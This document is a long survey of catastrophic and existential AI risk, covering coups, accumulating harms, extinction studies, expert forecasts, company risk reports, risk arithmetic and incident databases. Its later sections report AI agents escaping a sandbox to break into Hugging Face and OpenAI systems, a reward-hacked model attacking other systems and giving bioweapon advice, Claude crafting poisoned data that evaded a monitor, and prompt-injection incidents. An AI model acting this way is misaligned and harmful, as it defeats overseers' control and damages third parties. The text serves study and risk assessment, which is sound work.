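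Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group that controlled them could take over a country with much less help, then use the same systems to find and suppress opponents. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and exclusive access to the most powerful models for a few people.

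A coup would become an existential catastrophe only if the new regime gained control of the whole world, or enough of it to decide humanity's future, and then lasted indefinitely. Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, allies rebelled or a foreign power won a war. AI might remove some of these weaknesses, for example because machine soldiers don't defect, but it is much less clear whether it could remove all of them.

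### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh calls a takeover by a superintelligent machine "decisive" because a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe. Ord has defended this way of thinking about existential catastrophes in general. Kasirzadeh also proposes an "accumulative" type, in which many lesser harms from AI weaken society over years until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

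Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligent machine. Personalised propaganda and fake evidence have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy.

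Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because their citizens no longer believe what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation fails to recover.

The harms do more damage together than separately because each one weakens the defences against the others. A society can usually repair a power grid if its institutions work, and can usually deal with a wave of false news if it has reliable electricity. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other, to explain how a small disturbance can spread and grow once the system has passed a critical threshold.

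One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This suggests that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, and most economies and institutions recovered from the pandemic. The premise that survivors could never rebuild is the weakest part of this route. Kasirzadeh also allows for a milder version, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential.

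A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring this would take doesn't exist yet, but thinks the complexity reflects more realistically how AI affects society. The two types of catastrophe also call for different precautions. Preventing a decisive one calls for central oversight of the most advanced systems, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. To prevent an accumulative one, regulators in many sectors would have to share information about how harms combine, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis.

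### What it would take to kill everyone

In a study published in 2025, a RAND team led by Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme outcome. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at three possible means and asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

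| Means | Could it kill everyone? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | More than the world's 12,000 or so warheads, which could not irradiate all usable farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | A combination that kills nearly everyone infected, rapid worldwide spread, and some way to reach communities that isolate themselves |
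| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger gases | Secret production of a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic |

Causing human extinction with a pathogen would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The stronger greenhouse gases are more worrying in one way, because they last for hundreds or thousands of years and could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But to produce enough of them, people or machines would have to run an enormous chemical industry without international monitors stopping it.

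The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident, but says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen accidentally.

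The first of these requirements is open to dispute. The paperclip machine removes people because they might interfere, not because extinction is its final goal. It would still have to decide to get rid of them at some point, but it could reach that decision from almost any starting goal. The study also leaves out the two other kinds of existential catastrophe. An AI system or a dictator that had permanently taken control wouldn't need to hunt down the last isolated communities. The findings are therefore good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about existential risk as a whole.

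### What experts estimate

Katja Grace and colleagues carried out one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Randomly chosen groups answered differently worded questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

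| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The answers are also inconsistent as a set. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, but its median was twice as high. The wording evidently affected the answers a great deal. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and opinions may have changed in the three years since.

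*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports on a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, had months to exchange arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI led to the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

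Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, but both made short-term predictions about AI that researchers could check. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, so the lower estimates of extinction risk deserve some suspicion. However, a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that people would keep control of it.

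Vermeer's team doubted that such predictions are of any use for policy. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century, is also a considered personal judgement. The figures show that many informed people take the risk seriously, but we can't tell from them whether the true probability is closer to 0.4% or 10%.

### Evidence from current models

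AI companies now publish assessments of whether their existing models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways these claims could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities could change suddenly as they get larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

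METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of Anthropic's case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

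The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Even so, their reasons for calling the risk "low" matter more than the rating itself, because if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor may not be.

AI research is one ability that could make this happen quickly, because AI systems that improve their successors would leave people less time to find and fix misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access to private data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

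Better measurements would help, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". A model may also do well on a company's alignment tests because its training taught it to, and this is hard to tell apart from real alignment.

### Is the argument too speculative?

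Critics point out that nobody has observed an existential catastrophe caused by AI, so the argument that one could happen depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They object to both utopian and dystopian predictions that treat AI as something like a separate species.

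Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the paperclip argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and this includes the ability to reflect on its goals, so the machine could also question whether paperclips are worth making. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for a narrower ability to find effective means to a fixed goal.

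Defenders can answer that understanding a reason is different from being motivated by it. A fraudster may know why fraud is wrong and still commit it. A machine could likewise understand every argument against making paperclips and keep making them, because its training had not made it act on those arguments. Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds only if enough intelligence would change a system's goals, and nobody has shown that it would.

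Researchers can also test some of the premises without waiting for a disaster, by measuring whether models hide their abilities, resist correction or gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Such evidence makes parts of the argument less speculative, but it doesn't test the largest step, from a contained incident to a permanent loss of control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that the conditions that could trigger such risks are still not understood well enough. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut systems down.

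### Will institutions slow AI down?

Other sceptics accept that AI will become extremely capable but doubt that it will transform society as quickly as it improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology does, and think this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulations.

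They are similarly cautious about the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. They take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

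Such delays would give people time to notice and correct problems, which weakens the case for expecting a sudden takeover. But they offer less protection where few institutions can hold up the use of an AI system. Criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, and a misaligned system wouldn't either. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research long before a hospital would be allowed to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, records a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

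Kapoor and colleagues still want many kinds of defence against these risks, including alignment, and call society's resilience the most neglected. Resilience would be especially valuable against accumulating harms, because those do the most damage when institutions are already weak. But these harms would also gradually weaken the institutions that are supposed to slow AI down.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

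Another complaint is that talk of extinction, true or not, draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The dispute has sometimes been personal. Kasirzadeh recalls an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that the concerns of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that warned of AI catastrophe, described immediate harms to society or emphasised benefits. The participants then rated how worried they were about different risks. If the complaint were right,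 people who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate ones, which worried participants much more in every case. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two kinds of risk.

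They don't settle whether the subject distracts politicians, funders and researchers, whose time and money are limited. A grant for research on superintelligence can't also pay for an investigation of biased hiring software, and a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. To test this version of the complaint, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation over time.

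Some work helps reduce both kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh's example is research into why models produce the outputs they do, which began with concerns about fairness and is now also used to look for dangerous misalignment. Vermeer argues that safety research is worth funding even if one doubts that AI could cause extinction, because it also reduces smaller and more certain harms. He also recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would make humanity safer even if AI never became a threat.

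## How the risks differ in probability, severity and evidence

Governments and companies have limited time and money for reducing AI risks, so they need a way to compare accidents, attacks and existential catastrophe. One way is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity. This works well for common accidents, because people can measure how often they happen. It is harder to do for attacks, because attackers can change the probability by choosing when and how to strike, and for an existential catastrophe, which has no past frequency to measure.

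### Averages, worst cases and single events

Engineers usually reason about accidents in terms of averages. Suppose that d is the design of a system, x is the situation in which someone uses it, and L(d, x) is the resulting loss. The engineer's aim is:

minimise over d the average of L(d, x)

The average covers the situations the engineer expects, weighted by how often they occur. A very rare failure adds little to the average unless it is extremely harmful.

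An attacker doesn't pick situations at random, so a defender has a different aim:

minimise over d [ maximum of L(d, x) over every x the attacker can bring about ]

This is called a min–max problem, and adversarial training is one attempt to solve it.

The two aims can favour opposite designs. For example, one filter for harmful requests might let through one in 1,000 at random, while another lets through only those containing an odd phrase that ordinary users type once in a million requests. With ordinary users, the second filter fails 1,000 times less often. But someone who knows the phrase can get every request past it, whereas getting one request past the first filter would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

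Neither averaging over many cases nor looking only at the worst case suits existential risk very well. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can average over many of them. Extinction is a conceivable outcome of almost any plan for advanced AI, including stopping and letting a less careful rival continue, so a rule that considered only the worst outcome could hardly choose between plans. People have to estimate the probability from indirect evidence, such as models' abilities and their behaviour in tests, which is partly why expert estimates differ so much.

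### Safety, security and a third column

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare the first two ways of reasoning, safety and security. It compares what each protects, which threats each assumes, how each frames the problem, and how governance and liability work in each. The first two columns below follow this framework, and the third extends it to existential catastrophe.

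| | Accidents (safety) | Attacks (security) | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to protect | People and their surroundings, from the system | The system, from hostile outsiders | Humanity's long-term future |
| Threat model | Faults and unusual conditions | An adversary who adapts | Accident, attack, or an AI system that resists control |
| Problem framing | Lower the average loss | Lower the worst loss an adversary can force | Lower the chance of one unrepeatable loss |
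| Governance and liability | Standards, procedures, compensation | Screening, access control, deterrence | Precautions beforehand, since no court could award damages afterwards |

Qi and colleagues class uncontrolled AI as a long-term safety concern. But a misaligned system that looked for gaps in its controls would behave much like an attacker, so a test of average behaviour could miss the danger even with no hostile person involved.

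The first row of the table helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics say that jailbreaking a chatbot does little harm, because the bomb instructions it gives are often too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard itself needs protecting. They argue that if attackers can break it now, when the consequences are moderate, developers should learn to defend it before more capable models depend on it.

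A safeguard that fails against attackers can still prevent accidents. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, describes a safety test in which several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Both results are useful, but good ratings under ordinary use are not evidence of security.

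Confusing safety with security can leave one of them out of the rules. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for medical devices but had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress made cybersecurity a legal requirement for manufacturers in 2022. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both, so two governments could sign an agreement on "AI safety" and disagree about whether it covers attacks.

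Liability is also less settled for attacks. Under US law, a company that released a model with no safeguards might have to pay for the harm that followed. If it had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that this broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues add that companies can point to the lack of any agreed best practice for stopping such attacks.

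### Three calculations and their assumptions

The first calculation concerns a fault that appears once in a million uses. In ten million uses, it should appear about ten times:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

This assumes that the rate stays the same and that real use resembles the use on which the estimate was based. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault, since 100,000 independent random trials would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

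A fault may occur by accident only once in a million uses, but an attacker who finds its trigger and can reproduce it will cause the fault every time. The accident rate therefore doesn't predict the number of successful attacks, which depends on how hard the trigger is to find and how many people learn about it. This assumes that the attacker can control the trigger. If the fault came from random errors in a computer chip, knowing about it might not help.

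The second calculation adds up a small risk over a long time. Suppose that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of getting through one year is 99.9%, so the risk over a century is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This calculation holds only if the yearly risk stays constant for as long as humanity survives. If the yearly risk rose to 1% after 20 years, the risk over the century would be about 56%. If it fell to zero after 30 years, the risk over the century would be about 3%.

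Uncertainty about the annual rate also changes the risk over a century. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI poses no existential danger and a 10% chance that it poses a risk of 1% a year. The average risk in the first year is 0.1%, but the risk over the century is about 6.3%, not the 9.5% that a constant risk of 0.1% a year would give. The total is lower because most of the uncertainty is about whether the danger exists, and if it doesn't, the risk stays at zero however long the period.

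The third calculation starts from a clean record. If thirty years pass without a catastrophe, how high could the yearly risk p have been? The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which thirty quiet years would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 9.5%

A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives an upper limit of 10% on the yearly risk. (The match with the 9.5% in the second calculation is a coincidence.) Thirty quiet years are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk above about 10%. But they are very weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1%, which would produce thirty quiet years about 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 quiet years.

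Even this weak limit assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. AI systems of the 1990s could not have taken over the world, so the fact that they did not is no evidence about the systems of 2026. Extinction raises a further problem, because anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived so far, however high the risk was.

### What the incident records count

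Frauds, crashes and other common harms leave records, and there are two large public collections of these records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them, a monitor based on news reports. World Internet Conference researchers counted about 2,700 of its records for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025. The monitor had more records for the first eight months of 2026 than for all of 2025.

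Software does nearly all the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify the event as an "incident", a "hazard" or neither. An incident is an event in which AI has directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly do so. The system examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around ten. The yearly totals include both incidents and hazards.

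A single record can therefore stand for very different things, as entries from September 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public list, show:

- A bank chief's warning about job losses is a hazard, and so is an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.
- A romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 victims is one incident.
- Anthropic's report on misuse of Claude, which described many operations, produced two incidents on consecutive days.
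- The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shares an entry with a copyright lawsuit.

As with the published hacking reports, growth in these records does not necessarily mean growth in actual incidents, as the World Internet Conference's researchers warn. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older records since, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 may not be fully comparable.

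The AI Incident Database instead relies on members of the public to submit news reports and on editors to decide which ones qualify. Stanford HAI reports totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, less than a tenth of the OECD's figures for the same years. Stanford HAI considers the database's records higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

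Language models have sorted 988 of these incidents by type of risk. The AI Incident Database lists the five largest of the seven categories, and the other two contain the remaining 40 incidents.

| Type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |
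| Human–computer interaction, and social, economic and environmental harms | 40 |

The low figure for privacy and security may understate how common attacks on AI systems are, because companies may not notice an attack or may prefer to keep it quiet. Each incident also goes into only one category, so a jailbreak used for fraud might count as misuse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists attacks among the newer entries, including hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court and a Morse code message that reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

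Atherton, who edits the database, also explains how its working methods affect the counts. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a large cluster from Kosovo, because fake election videos there prompted Atherton to search the local news and work backwards. The cluster reflects that search, so it can't be used to compare Kosovo with other countries.

The trends need the same caution. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Atherton told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention and that all reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies the database's records, found that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but this could be because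 journalists became more interested in deepfakes than in faulty software.

To turn these counts into rates, researchers would need to know how many harms go unreported and how much people use each system. For example, if reported robotaxi crashes doubled while the distance driven quadrupled, the number of reported crashes per mile would halve.

Better reporting wouldn't reveal the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose 5,000 harms are recorded each year, costing $100,000 each and $500 million in total, and there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion a year, 20 times as much, but there would probably be none on record for centuries, just as there would be none if it were impossible. Evidence about such risks has to come from other sources. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, the evidence for misuse risks comes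 from many real incidents, while the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from tests of models' abilities and from expert judgement.

### Ranking risks by expected loss

The dollar example ranked harms by expected loss, or probability times size. Applied to existential risk, this method can give astonishing answers, because the loss may include everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable. In a passage that the critic Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, an estimate that leaves out space colonies. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point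 would then be worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

The argument starts from beliefs that most people hold: future lives matter, saving more lives is better, and a small chance of preventing a huge loss can be worth paying for, which is why people insure their houses. Bostrom concluded that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe.

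Tiny chances of vast losses then outweigh everything else. Suppose that a government can either save ten million people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives. The gamble has an expected value of 100 million lives, ten times as much, so the rule recommends it. A government that took it would almost certainly save nobody, and ten million people would die. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes it as an apparent counterexample to the rule. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, but the choice between them changes the expected value a thousandfold.

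Fanaticism is hard to avoid, however. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. Suppose someone with a guaranteed prize can trade it for a gamble whose chance of winning is 1% smaller but whose prize is vastly larger. The trade looks good, and so does the next one on the same terms. After about 1,375 such trades, the chance of winning is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every trade, and thinks that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement, has given up a guaranteed prize for a tiny chance of a larger one, which Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless".

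To avoid this, a person could refuse one of the trades, however large the new prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this refusal "timid" because it means giving up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The other option is to reject the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A simple rule against fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose a factory exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-two-million risk of death. If its owners ignore every risk below one in a million, they ignore all ten million of these risks, although they should expect about five deaths. Another approach is to cap the value of any outcome. Each extra life then adds less value as the total approaches the cap, so the right choice today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient times. Russell examines principles meant to rule out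 such dependence on distant places and times.

A summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* gives another reason to hesitate. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let their ranking of two gambles change when all the prizes grow by the same factor, or accept that a tiny change in probability can outweigh any difference in the prizes. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* looks for a middle position. According to a summary of it, a person can leave some of these comparisons unsettled, without always preferring either the sure thing or the gamble.

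Other critics accept the method but dispute the numbers put into it. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v and that every century carries the same existential risk r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the expected value of the future rises by exactly fv, where v is the value of one century of human life. Removing this century's risk completely would therefore be worth one century of human life, because the risks of later centuries would remain. If successive centuries were worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain would be fv/r, where r is the risk per century. With a risk of 20% per century, that is at most five times the value of the first century. On these assumptions, reducing this century's risk is worth less if the estimated risk is high than if it is low.

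The figures become astronomical again if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will later fall close to zero, so anyone who relies on them has to argue for both claims. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises a different objection to Bostrom's rule of thumb. It argues that many other projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

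The puzzle about tiny probabilities matters less in deciding whether to take existential risk from AI seriously. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people, so someone can worry about it without letting tiny probabilities dominate their decisions. The puzzle matters more in choosing a particular project. If a grant lowered the risk by one in a billion, it would save eight expected lives among people alive today, or ten million with Bostrom's figure for the future. The grant's rank would then depend almost entirely on how much weight future people get and on a change in probability that nobody can measure.

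The World Internet Conference's researchers avoid this multiplication by judging urgency and potential consequences separately, without numerical thresholds. They recommend a rapid response to harms that spread quickly but do limited damage in each case, such as fraud. They recommend pre-deployment tests and shutdown options for harms that are urgent and could be widespread and irreversible. This approach matches the response to the kind of risk but includes no rule for dividing a fixed budget between risks.

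## How one kind of risk leads to another

Comparing risks one at a time can hide how one leads to another. The World Internet Conference's researchers describe AI risks that accumulate, interact and amplify one another as models gain tools and more organisations use them. A chain of events like this ends in serious harm only if every step happens, so it can be stopped at any step.

### From an attack to an accident

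Lin and colleagues give a simple example of a security failure leading to a safety failure, in which an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and the car crashes.

Several things have to happen before stickers on a stop sign can kill someone. The attacker needs a pattern that fools the software in passing cars, not just a classifier in a laboratory, and keeps working as a car approaches. Any driver, other sensors and emergency brakes must then all fail to stop the car before it enters the junction, and someone has to be in its way. When researchers tried sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars, most failed at the first step because they didn't fool the cars' software.

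Ordinary safety engineering often also limits the damage from attacks. An emergency brake, for example, can help whether the driver was distracted or an attacker fooled the car's camera. But the brake helps only if the attacker doesn't control it. Someone who broke into the car's central software might be able to steer the car, switch off the brake, and do the same to every other car running that software.

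Conversely, a model's flaws can make it easier to misuse or attack. Lin and colleagues point out that propagandists can exploit a model's predictable biases, and that an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. Fixing one flaw can also create another. For example, Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks sent suspicious requests to an older model that was easier to fool.

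### From stolen weights to large-scale misuse

A thief who wants to use a stolen model for crime has to get through four steps.

| Step | What must happen | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone copies the weights from the company's systems | Strict limits on access and on outgoing network traffic |
| Running the model | The thief gets enough powerful computers | Cost, although a state or a large criminal group could pay |
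| Removing safeguards | The thief retrains the copy until it stops refusing | Very little |
| Large-scale misuse | The thief, or people who get the model from the thief, attack many victims | The victims' defences, the police, and shortages of materials or skill |

A model's owner loses most of its influence after the first step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

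Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model not to refuse, using far less computing power than the original training took. The stolen model also lacks any protection that was outside the weights, such as the instructions and software it usually runs with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a hacking test, a model's tendency to break into surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

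The last step is harder to predict. LLaMA's leak didn't lead to a catastrophe, partly because the model couldn't do much. A thief also gains little from a stolen model if a free one is nearly as good, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match its own models' hacking abilities. Criminals could then use those models instead of stealing one, and better security at the leading companies would no longer prevent this kind of misuse.

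### From corrupted training data to a misaligned model

An attacker could also try to make a model misaligned by planting bad examples in its training data. The examples would have to get into the training set, pass the developer's screening and affect the model despite all the clean data. The model would then have to learn a general tendency to misbehave, and testers would have to miss it.

Training a model to behave badly at one narrow task can make it behave badly at others. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under many other conditions, including in models trained to reason step by step.

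A screening program can look for insecure code. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether less obvious data could have the same effect. Claude had to produce examples that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor much like the one Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

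The test deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise against the monitor. A real attacker probably couldn't, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The research model was also small and never deployed. The result therefore shows that data can pass a realistic screen and still cause misalignment, but not that an outsider could do this to a leading commercial model. Diluting poisoned data with clean data isn't a dependable defence either, since Clarke and colleagues found that it can strengthen the poison.

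Training can also go wrong in this way without an attacker. Developers train agents on practice tasks and reward success, but some tasks have flaws that let an agent collect the reward by cheating, which researchers call "reward hacking". Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own practice environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that met the grading program's criteria. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

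When Anthropic froze changes to its practice environments in April and checked them, it flagged more than 10% for problems including opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of what followed.

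| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident, and they later rebuild the affected service |
| 8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents use passwords that they found exposed online, and previously unknown flaws, to get into Hugging Face |
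| 13–19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems and gain full control of one cluster of computers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the company informs Hugging Face and the public |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with login details for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

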